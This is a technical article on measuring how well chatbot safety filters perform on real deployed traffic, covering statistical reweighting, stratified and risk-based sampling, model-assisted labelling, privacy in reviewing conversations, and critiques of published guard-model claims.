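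The weights become useless if the classifier can separate the dataset from the traffic too well. When it assigns a 99.9% probability that a message came from the traffic, that message's weight is 999. If one message in a dataset of 1,000 has that weight and the other 999 have a weight of 1, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 4. Analysts often cap large weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. Giving the classifier only a few features that affect the filter, such as length, language and topic, prevents some of these extreme weights.

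Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) compared weighting methods on more than 30,000 opt-in interviews. It found that propensity weighting was never more effective than raking. Surveys record far fewer details about a person than a conversation contains, so the result may not apply to chat data. Still, it gives testers little reason to prefer a classifier over raking when good totals are available.

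*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses such ratios to estimate how a language model will score on deployed questions. The method assumes that questions with the same recorded profile give the same results in testing and deployment, and that the test data includes every profile found in deployment. An empty group violates the second assumption, whichever classifier the operator uses.

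### Covariate shift and label shift

The right weights depend on how the dataset differs from the traffic. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) distinguishes two cases.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of conversations | The share that are harmful |
| What stays the same | The chance that a given conversation is harmful | What harmful and harmless conversations look like |
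| Weight | Conversation type's share of the traffic divided by its share of the dataset | Label's share of the traffic divided by its share of the dataset |

Label shift occurs when a tester draws harmful and harmless conversations from one log at different rates. Suppose a test set has 500 of each, and 1% of the traffic is harmful. Each harmful conversation gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and each harmless one a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If the filter catches 450 of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5 of the harmless ones, its precision is 99% before weighting and 48% after. Recall and the false-positive rate don't change, because all conversations with the same label have the same weight.

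Label weights would therefore have left the homework helper's recall at 90.2%, because all 1,000 messages in that example are harmful. The mix of topics among the harmful messages had changed, and correcting for that requires weights by topic.

Demo data usually differs from a product's traffic in both the share of conversations that are harmful and the kinds of conversations it contains. A tester can correct for these differences separately. The tester first weights the harmful conversations by kind to estimate recall, and the harmless ones by kind to estimate the false-positive rate. Combining these two rates with the share of the product's conversations that are harmful then gives precision.

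Covariate weights can fail when the recorded characteristics are too coarse. Lipton and colleagues give the example of predicting pneumonia from a cough alone. In an epidemic, a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia, so adjusting for how many patients cough will not give the right number of cases. Similarly, if pupils start copying a dangerous stunt from a video, a larger share of chemistry questions will be harmful, and weighting by topic won't account for the change.

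*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change on a system that sorts users' requests and declines to act when it is unsure. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, the system's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact shares restored precision to 93.5%, but the system acted on only 45.5% of requests.

In another experiment, researchers changed the correct answers for some requests but left the mix of requests alone. Weights based on the requests didn't help, because the requests looked the same as before. At 5% severity, new labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests the system acted on. A new policy has the same effect on a harm filter. Messages from before and after the change may look identical, in which case every weight will be 1 even though the old labels are wrong.

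### Where to find deployed shares

An operator can estimate each topic's share of traffic from the product's log, but outsiders have to rely on published figures, such as the usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures describe all conversations, most of which are harmless, so they can be used to reweight a false-positive rate. They are poorly suited to reweighting recall, because the topics of harmful conversations can differ greatly from those of conversations in general.

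Figures on harmful traffic often come from a filter, so they inherit its errors. In the three-group example, the true shares are 30% sexual content, 40% self-harm and 30% violence. A company that published the topics of its flagged messages would report 42%, 36% and 22%, even if the filter raised no false alarms. A tester who used the published shares as weights would estimate recall at 72.6% instead of 67.5%, because the filter undercounts the topics it detects poorly.

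A tester could recover the true shares by dividing each published share by the filter's recall on that topic, then rescaling the results to total 100%. But the tester would need to know the filter's recall on deployed messages about each topic. A kind of harm that the filter missed completely would have a published share of zero, so this method could not recover its true share.

When a filter also raises false alarms, a tester can estimate the overall prevalence from

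prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes, using a table of how often the classifier gives each label to items of each true class. They prove that the estimates approach the true shares as the data grows, provided label shift holds, every class in the target data also appears in the source data, and the classifier's results can distinguish the classes.

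When a harm is rare, the formula is very sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If a filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.089% of messages, the estimated prevalence is 0.1%. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.9%, the prevalence is 0.21%, more than twice as high. Assuming a rate of 1.1% would give a negative prevalence. Hardly any public dataset gives a false-positive rate for deployed traffic to within a tenth of a percentage point.

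### Weighting failure rates by prevalence

The earlier figures for Claude 3 Haiku, for which Yu and colleagues multiplied failure rates by prevalence in WildChat, covered only self-harm and hate. Sexual content and violence are more common there. (The paper's main text swaps the figures for sexual content and violence, but its appendix has them in the right order.)

| Category | Share of WildChat | Model fails to refuse | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
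|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 19.4% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 15.2% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 4.9% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 1 |

The failure rates for sexual content and violence are fairly close, but the expected failures differ almost tenfold. A tester can calculate a filter's expected failures the same way, by multiplying the prevalence of each kind of harm by the share of it that the filter misses.

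Yu and colleagues write that this weighting preserves the ranking of models. It does within a single category, but adding the categories together can reverse the ranking. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of prompts across these four categories, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83%. But because Opus refused fewer sexual prompts, it would fail about 2,000 times per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370 times, if the categories don't overlap. On a school product with little sexual content, Opus could fail less often than Llama.

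Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to explain why an average over categories can mislead. If a bridge has one span of 2 meters and one of 8, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing it spends 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 meters. The average score on a benchmark with equal numbers of prompts per category is like the 5-meter figure. Real users may get better or worse results than that score suggests, depending on whether they mostly ask about topics the system handles well.

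The prevalence estimates are less reliable than the calculation itself, because they come from automatic classifiers and, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a biased sample. They say they want to show the effect of prevalence, not to estimate risk precisely. Their calculation also ignores severity, although one bad reply about suicide may matter more than many sexual stories.

For another benchmark, on teenagers' mental health, the same researchers took the frequency of each problem from a survey of US students instead of from chat logs. Using a survey avoids a filter's errors, but teenagers with a problem may not mention it to a chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the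 users and Claude 3%. An operator comparing filters for one product should leave out such market shares, since the users would be the same with either filter.

### Are requests in the same group equally easy to detect?

All these weights depend on exchangeability, which here means that requests in the same group are as easy to detect in the dataset as in the traffic. There are several reasons to doubt this for demo data.

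People testing a demo may mention self-harm outright, while a pupil in distress may only hint at it. Both messages belong in the self-harm group, but a filter is more likely to catch the blunt one. When a product's filter blocks a request, some users will also reword it until it gets through, so the product's harmful traffic will include more messages that the filter misses. Visitors to a demo without a filter have no reason to do this.

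Publishers can also make a dataset differ from deployed traffic. If they remove flagged conversations, as in the public version of WildChat, a filter similar to the flagging tool will score lower on the dataset than on the traffic.

Writing style can affect test scores even when the content is the same. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite test questions as 1,200 different characters might phrase them, and checked separately that the needed information remained. The scores of all ten tested models changed with the style, and some styles gave consistently low scores. The tests covered reading, common sense and programming rather than harm filtering, and a model imitating a teenager may not write like one. Still, the results make it doubtful that a filter will do equally well on hobbyists' and pupils' messages about the same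 topic.

For filters, the differences can be large. One filter in Rashid and colleagues' tests passed self-harm queries from their own generator about four times as often as human-written ones, yet weighting by topic would treat the two sets as interchangeable. (Fomin's attempts to close a similar gap by reweighting a classifier's training data also failed.)

A tester without labels from the traffic can still look for signs that the weighting is inadequate. If recall on self-harm messages differs greatly between two public datasets labeled under the same policy, grouping messages by topic alone is too coarse. The tester can also add characteristics to the weighting one at a time and see whether the estimate changes. In the Xbox polls, adding party cut the apparent swing by more than half, which showed that weighting by demographics alone had been inadequate. An estimate that stops changing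 is only weak evidence that the weighting is adequate, because a characteristic that nobody recorded could still change it.

The tester can also calculate how much a given difference would affect recall. Suppose the harmful messages that the filter misses had 0.6 times the odds of entering the dataset that the ones it catches had, the figure Metrick and Wang found for Republican voters. The odds that the filter catches a harmful deployed message would then be 0.6 times the odds in the dataset. In the three-group example, recall would fall from 95% to 92% for sexual content, from 60% to 47% for self-harm, and from 50% to 38% for violence. Overall recall would be about 58% instead of 67.5%. There is no evidence that the figure for chat messages is 0.6, and it could be above 1, in which case the weighted recall would be too low. To measure it, the company would have to label some of its own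 pupils' messages.

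## Drawing a labelled sample from deployed traffic

A company that runs a filter can draw conversations at random from its own log and have people label them, which outsiders usually can't do. A few thousand labels are enough to measure the false-positive rate. Measuring recall usually takes far more, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber the harmful ones that the filter misses.

### Why the false-positive rate is easy to measure

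Suppose the homework helper's filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If engineers label 5,000 harmless messages drawn at random, their estimate will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the true rate. This margin depends on the number of messages sampled and hardly at all on the size of the log, so it would be almost the same for a log of a million messages or ten billion. The skewed set of a million chat logs described earlier was about as useful for estimating prevalence as ten random messages, so a random sample of 5,000 would be worth 500 times as much.

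The operator can save more work by labeling flagged conversations separately from the rest. Suppose a larger chatbot handles 10 million conversations in a month and its filter flags 20,000 of them. Reviewers label a random sample from each group.

| | Conversations | Labeled | Harmful among labeled | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,980,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 998 |

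The filter flagged about 11,000 of the nearly 10 million harmless conversations, so its false-positive rate is 0.11%, with a margin of error of about 0.006 percentage points. Almost all of that precision comes from the 1,000 labels on flagged conversations, because the total number of harmless conversations is close to 10 million regardless of how many harmful ones the filter missed.

### Why recall is hard to measure

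The same table gives a recall of 9,000 / 9,998, or 90%, but that figure depends on the single harmful conversation that reviewers found among the 10,000 unflagged ones. They would have estimated recall at 100% if they had found none, and at 82% if they had found two.

Finding one harmful conversation in a sample of 10,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000 for the true rate. The filter could therefore have missed between 25 and 5,600 harmful conversations, so its recall could be between 62% and 99.7%. Uncertainty about the 9,000 harmful conversations it caught would widen that range slightly.

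Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, suggest estimating the rate of missed harm to within 20% of its true value. That requires about 96 harmful conversations in the unflagged sample, whatever the rate. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 960,000 to find that many. At a minute each, this would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

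### Sampling more heavily where harm is likely

The usual remedy is to score every unflagged conversation with a second model and label a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Suppose the filter missed 1,000 harmful conversations, and 900 of them are among the 100,000 that the second model rates riskiest. Reviewers label 5,000 of those 100,000 and 5,000 of the remaining unflagged conversations.

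| Risk score | Conversations | Missed by the filter | Labeled | Weight per label | Harmful found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 20 | 45 |
| Low | 9,880,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,976 | 0.05 |

The reviewers can't simply count the harmful conversations they find, because they have deliberately over-sampled the risky ones. They correct for this as the homework helper's engineers did with their English and Spanish conversations, by dividing each result by its chance of selection. This is called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

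estimated share = (1 / N) × sum over labeled conversations of (label / chance of selection)

Here N is the number of conversations in the population, and the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A conversation with a one-in-20 chance of selection appears in one draw out of 20 on average and counts for 20 when it does, so it counts once per draw on average. Every conversation must have a chance above zero, because one that can't be selected never counts.

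This design reduces the typical error in the estimated number of missed conversations from about 1,000 to about 460. A simple random sample would need about 46,000 labels to do as well. The second model doesn't have to be accurate, because its scores are used only to choose which conversations the reviewers look at. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor model makes the estimate noisier but can't bias it.

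But the low-score group can still distort the recall estimate. In about 19 draws out of 20, the reviewers will find nothing harmful there and estimate recall at around 91%. In the other draw, they will find one harmful conversation, which counts as 1,976, and the estimate will drop to about 76%. Finding none among 5,000 is also consistent with up to about 5,900 missed harmful conversations in that group. An operator who needs a firm lower limit on recall therefore has to keep labeling low-score conversations. If 30,000 were labeled and none were harmful, the upper limit on missed conversations in that group would fall to about 1,000.

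It also helps to choose a second model that can catch harmful messages the filter misses, since reviewers will rarely see the messages that both miss.

Wei and colleagues tested the approach on 1.7 million labelled comments from news sites. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and grouped the comments that passed it by a language model's scores. They then used a small pilot sample from each group to find where further labels would help most. Their best design needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, but their worst was no better than random. About 4% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic, however, so they were far easier to find than most harms in chatbot traffic.

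Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined grouping with unequal chances of selection inside each group. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 900 random ones. On a set of breast-cancer records, sampling by risk score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it better than random. On a second set of digits, however, sampling by score without groups did better than the combination. The study measured how often each classifier was wrong overall, so the gains may not carry over to measuring recall.

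### How Pinterest samples its traffic every day

Dobi and colleagues' system at Pinterest, which estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy, is a useful model because it has run daily for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues begin with every post that somebody saw that day and give each one a weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

A post's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. The exponent ν controls how strongly the sample favors popular posts, and γ does the same for posts that Pinterest's safety models score as risky. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps the chance above zero for posts with very low scores. Pinterest assigns the day's median score to posts that have none, so that new content can still be sampled.

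A chatbot operator who wants to count private conversations equally would set ν to 0, so that views have no effect. With γ at 1 and ε at 0.001, a conversation with a risk score of 0.9 would be about 90 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.009, and would get about a ninetieth of the weight.

To draw the sample in one pass, the system gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) / weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. A language model then labels those posts under the written policy. The estimate is

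prevalence = sum of (views × label / chance) / sum of (views / chance)

This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which is closely related to Horvitz-Thompson but is for designs in which the same post can be drawn more than once. If γ were 0 and ν were 1, a post's chance of being drawn would be proportional to its views. The ratio of the two would then be the same for every post, and the formula would reduce to the unweighted share of sampled posts that violate the policy.

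In production, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts, depending on the policy, by sampling on both risk and views as by sampling on views alone. They keep the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

A sample can favor risky posts too strongly. In a simulated population, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. A few posts with tiny chances of selection had such large weights that they dominated the estimate, and the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels.

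Pinterest's dashboards show the effective sample size, the number of violating posts in the sample and the width of the interval. The count of violating posts is needed because the effective sample size can stay nearly the same when the estimates become less precise. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores much less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but the interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size barely changed, while the share of violating posts in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that finds enough violating posts.

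The system measures prevalence, but an operator could measure recall with the same kind of sample by running the filter on every sampled conversation. Recall is the total weight of the harmful conversations the filter flags, divided by the total weight of all harmful conversations.

### Adding a model's labels to human ones

A language model can label a million conversations for much less than people can, but its labels contain mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses the model's labels on everything and human labels on a random sample to correct them:

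estimate = model's average over all conversations + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model marks 3.0% of a million conversations as harmful. People label a random 1,000 of them and mark 20 as harmful, while the model marks 32 of the same 1,000. The model's rate on the sample is 1.2 points too high, so the estimated harmful share of the full million is 1.8%. Kawano and colleagues explain that survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". If conversations had unequal chances of selection, the difference between the model's label and the human label for each sampled conversation would be divided by that conversation's chance of selection, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

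A later version called PPI++ lets the analyst decide how far to rely on the model:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average over all conversations − model's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the model's labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones, and is about 0.56 in this example.

| Method | Estimated prevalence | Margin of error, in points |
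|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.0% | 0.87 |
| Original formula | 1.8% | 0.78 |
| PPI++ | 1.9% | 0.62 |

The original formula barely helps because the model's labels differ from the reviewers' on 16 conversations, nearly as many as the 20 that are harmful. PPI++ helps more, giving an estimate about as precise as one from 2,000 human labels.

Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, ran simulations that combined 500 human labels with 1,000 model labels. When the correlation between the two kinds of label was 0.9, the resulting estimate was about as precise as one from 1,100 human labels alone. When the correlation was 0.1, it was about as precise as one from 500, so adding the model labels neither helped nor hurt.

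Martinon and colleagues advise using the ordinary formula for the margin of error only with at least 50 human labels. Their simulations used an outcome that occurred 55% of the time, and 50 labels are far too few for a rare harm. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. The human labels also have to come from a probability sample, since model predictions did nothing to remove the selection bias in the PRISM exercise.

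### When labeling errors outnumber the harmful conversations

An operator who relies on a model's labels without correcting them can badly misestimate the prevalence of rare harms. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and the model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly marks 900 harmful conversations and wrongly marks 999 harmless ones. The reported prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true 0.1%.

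The effect on recall can be worse. If this labeler had read the 10,000 unflagged conversations in the earlier example, it would have marked about 11 as harmful, 10 of them wrongly. The operator would then have estimated that the filter missed nearly 11,000 harmful conversations and that its recall was 45% instead of 90%. People can prevent this error by checking only those 11 conversations. Harmful conversations that the labeler overlooks are harder to find, because people have to read the ones it marked as harmless.

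If people can't check every conversation the labeler marked as harmful, the operator can correct the share marked as harmful with the Rogan-Gladen formula. This is the formula given earlier for estimating prevalence from a filter's flags, with the labeler's error rates in place of the filter's. Here it gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

As before, the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the labeler wrongly marked 10. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, with a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.17%. This sensitivity is why Pinterest spends most of its validation effort on harmless posts.

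The correction also fails when the labeler can hardly tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the denominator, recall minus the false-positive rate, is then close to zero. If a labeler marked 30% of harmful conversations and 20% of harmless ones, any error in the reported prevalence would grow tenfold. The correction fails too when the labeler marks nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number, whatever the labeler's error rates are. In one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, the model judge marked nothing as defective, although people confirmed 23 defects.

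An operator can use Rogan-Gladen with error rates measured on other data, whereas prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the traffic itself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) counts this as an advantage of Rogan-Gladen, because the correction stays valid when the mix of harmful and harmless cases changes. But the labeler's error rates must stay the same, and they can vary greatly with the type of conversation, as the two sets of chemistry questions showed for a filter. Human labels from the current traffic are therefore safer when an operator can get them.

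### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues applied much of this procedure to Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. They drew 20,000 random conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians then read the 344 conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

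The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the safety classifier had missed, including one in which the user wrote about self-harm in an invented code of shapes and colors. The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, its recall on the conversations the judge flagged would be 456 / 536, or 85%. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, though, the chatbot had told the user where to get help in a crisis.

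None of this would reveal cases that both the judge and the classifier missed. To look for those, clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing what either system had decided. They found six cases, all of which the judge had flagged. Its estimated recall was therefore 100%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is 54% to 100%.

The chatbot had also given crisis information in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the whole system fails to act on a risk in at most 0.50% of all conversations. Only about 1% of conversations contained any risk, so a rate of 0.50% would mean that the system failed in about half of the conversations where someone was at risk. The audit found no sign of a failure rate that high, but 600 conversations are too few to rule it out.

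Reviewers' time also limited the audit. In the first half, clinicians read every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once in its four runs. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in the second half they read only conversations flagged three or four times. The change probably missed few complete failures, because in the first half clinicians had found none among the conversations flagged once or twice.

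### What Anthropic's refusal rates show

Anthropic has published some of the few figures for a filter on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. A filter for chemical-weapons content raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points. The sample was large enough to show that the filter would disturb few ordinary users.

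The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of queries. This was a shadow deployment, in which a company runs a filter on live traffic to see what it would flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% figure the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines it as the share of all queries that were refused.

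The distinction makes little difference to harmless users. The system would flag about 500 queries in a million, so even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%.

The summary also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts conversations and the other queries, and the filters covered different weapons. In a closer comparison in the paper, a version of the older design flagged 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop to 0.05% about a third.

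Neither refusal rate gives any information about recall. If 100 of the million queries were attempts to get help with weapons, the 500 flags might include all of them or none. Anthropic's evidence that its filters stop harmful requests comes from people it invited to attack the system and from prompts written to test it. The paper on the newer system doesn't report recall on live traffic.

That may be a reasonable choice for a harm this rare. If one conversation in 10,000 asked for help with chemical weapons, a random sample of 5,000 would probably contain none. The newer system's risk score could make sampling more efficient. Its first stage uses little compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful second stage. Reviewers could label many of the conversations that the first stage sent on and the second stage cleared, plus a smaller number from the other 94.5%. But a request that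 fooled the first stage would be in that 94.5%, where reviewers would be unlikely to find it.

The paper also provides a small test of how well a public dataset predicts a filter's behavior in production. Anthropic set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production, one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%. The WildChat rate was the right order of magnitude, but it did not show that one filter would refuse almost twice as much live traffic as the other.

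### Privacy, and what outsiders can ask for

Labeling deployed traffic requires a person or a model to read conversations that users may have thought were private. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about this kind of review. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a 2025 court ruling that, in Europe, the company that collects the data has a duty to tell users about it.

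Good sampling can reduce how much people have to read. In the example with two risk groups, 10,000 labels were as useful as 46,000. But sampling by risk also leads reviewers to the conversations users would least want a stranger to see, such as those about self-harm. Pinterest has a model do most of the labeling and stores samples in restricted tables for a limited time. For their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used software to remove identifying details first and published only overall rates. Removing details can affect the labels, though, because a threat against a named classmate may look like fiction without the name.

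Outside evaluators can recalculate a filter's false-positive rate, precision and recall, with margins of error, without reading any conversations. They can ask how many conversations the filter processed in the period and which ones the company excluded, such as those of users who opted out of data sharing. For flagged and unflagged conversations separately, they can ask for the total, the number that reviewers labeled and the number of those that were harmful. These figures are enough if the company sampled at random within each group. If some conversations in a group were more likely to be sampled than others, evaluators also need the probability of selection for each labeled conversation. If a model did the labeling, they should ask for its error rates and how many human labels those rates are based on.

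The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. The rule was written for platforms such as social networks and may not cover a private chatbot. It also does not define "accuracy". Because most comments were harmless, Wei and colleagues' keyword filter classified nearly 95% of them correctly while catching only a third of the toxic ones. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead of accuracy.

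An evaluator who doubts that a company's sample was random can ask the company to finalize its list of eligible conversations before the evaluator supplies the starting number for the random-number generator. This prevents the company from redrawing the sample until the result looks good, though it can still leave conversations off the list.

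## Judging and wording a claim that a filter generalizes

Few developers publish results from a random sample of deployed traffic. Most test their filters on public datasets, and many also claim that the filters are robust or generalize. A reader can usually replace such a claim with a narrower one that the data support, then work out how much deployed traffic would have to differ from the test data for the filter to perform too poorly.

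### What three filter reports support

Alibaba's broadest claim for Qwen3Guard is that it supports 119 languages and dialects, "ensuring robust performance in global and cross-lingual applications" (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). The team tested it on prompts in 40 languages and replies in 17, so at least 79 of the 119 have no test results. The replies are translations of WildGuardTest, which language models wrote. A good score in Korean therefore shows that the filter can read Korean, but not that it can handle what Korean users ask.

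The prompts come from RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The best mode for these prompts is the opposite of the best mode for ToxicChat. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version.

| Prompts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| RTP-LX, English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| RTP-LX, average of the 30 less prominent languages | 83.9 | 43.9 |

An operator who chose loose mode because of the ToxicChat result would get a much worse filter for toxic prompts in those 30 languages. The data support a claim about strict mode on RTP-LX in each language, but not a claim about any product's users.

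Gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that reasoning helps the models "generalize over newly written policies". OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes the main test, in which a model read several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it applied all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from.

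OpenAI doesn't say how many texts or policies the test included, where the texts came from, or whether the models had trained on those policies. If mistakes were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies, or about 93% if there were ten. The result supports the claim that extra training improved performance on OpenAI's own test, but it supports a claim about newly written policies only if the test policies were new to the model.

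OpenAI is more careful about a small difference on its 2022 moderation set. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9 and an internal OpenAI model had 82.8, and OpenAI notes that this gap isn't statistically significant.

In the third report, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested a filter called Polyglot-DC2-Guard on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. They write that it comes within one F1 point of the strongest open filter, the middle-sized Qwen3Guard, while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

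Many of the non-English items among the 72,229 are translations of WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0, which are also among the English benchmarks, so there are far fewer distinct prompts than items. The prompts also don't come from the traffic of any one product. The items therefore can't be treated as a random sample of 72,229 independent items, which would give a margin of error below 0.4 percentage points.

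The figure for harmless prompts comes from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8% of them and Qwen3Guard flagged 23.8%. But the F1 scores use whichever Qwen3Guard mode did better on each benchmark, which gave it 83.1 on ToxicChat. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of Qwen3Guard at one fixed threshold, where it flagged the same 23.8% of PHTest but had an F1 of only 69.0 on ToxicChat. The 83.1 and the 23.8% therefore probably come from different modes, and an operator couldn't get both at once. The gap in false alarms would probably be smaller with Qwen3Guard in loose mode, and Polyglot-DC2-Guard might have the higher F1 on some of the benchmarks if Qwen3Guard were in strict mode.

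Small differences between filters also need margins of error. Lek and colleagues report the best average F1 for their own filter, but it scored 84.91 and WildGuard scored 84.83. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares 15 filters, acknowledges that it gives no confidence intervals for the differences between them. It also scores each filter only on items for which that filter gave a usable verdict. If a filter gave no usable verdict on 5% of harmful messages and caught 90% of the rest, its reported recall would be 90%, but its recall would be 85.5% in a product that let messages without a verdict through. The paper reports how many verdicts each filter failed to give, so readers can check for this.

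### How much harder would deployed messages have to be?

Even after careful weighting, a dataset may still overrepresent messages that are easy for the filter to classify, because people were more likely to contribute them. A tester can't detect this bias from the labels alone, but can do a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under a range of assumptions about the bias. A tipping-point analysis is a sensitivity analysis that finds the assumption at which the conclusion would change.

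Suppose an operator requires a recall of at least 80%, and a filter catches 90% of 400 harmful test messages whose mix of topics already matches the product's. The filter misses 10% of the test messages, and the operator allows it to miss up to 20% of harmful messages in deployment. The filter would fail the requirement if its miss rate in deployment were more than twice its miss rate on the test.

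The tester can also express this as a difference in selection. If messages that the filter catches were more likely to enter the dataset than messages it misses, measured recall would be too high. The required recall is just met when the ratio of those two chances is

tipping point = [tested recall / (1 − tested recall)] / [required recall / (1 − required recall)]

Here the tipping point is 9 / 4, or 2.25. Suppose the filter catches 800 of 1,000 harmful messages in deployment. If the caught messages are 2.25 times as likely to enter the dataset as the missed ones, they count as 1,800 against the 200 missed, and measured recall is 90%.

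With 400 test messages, chance alone could account for a difference of 3 percentage points in measured recall. If the filter's recall on such messages were really 87%, the tipping point would be about 1.7.

Some operators may find it easier to imagine a hidden group of harder messages that nobody recorded as a separate kind. The filter catches 90% of the other messages, and the hidden group brings overall recall down to 80% when

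hidden group's share = (tested recall − required recall) / (tested recall − recall in the hidden group)

| Recall in the hidden group | Share of harmful traffic that lowers overall recall to 80% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 0% | 11% |

If one harmful message in five used slang that halved the filter's recall, to 45%, overall recall would be 81%, barely above the requirement.

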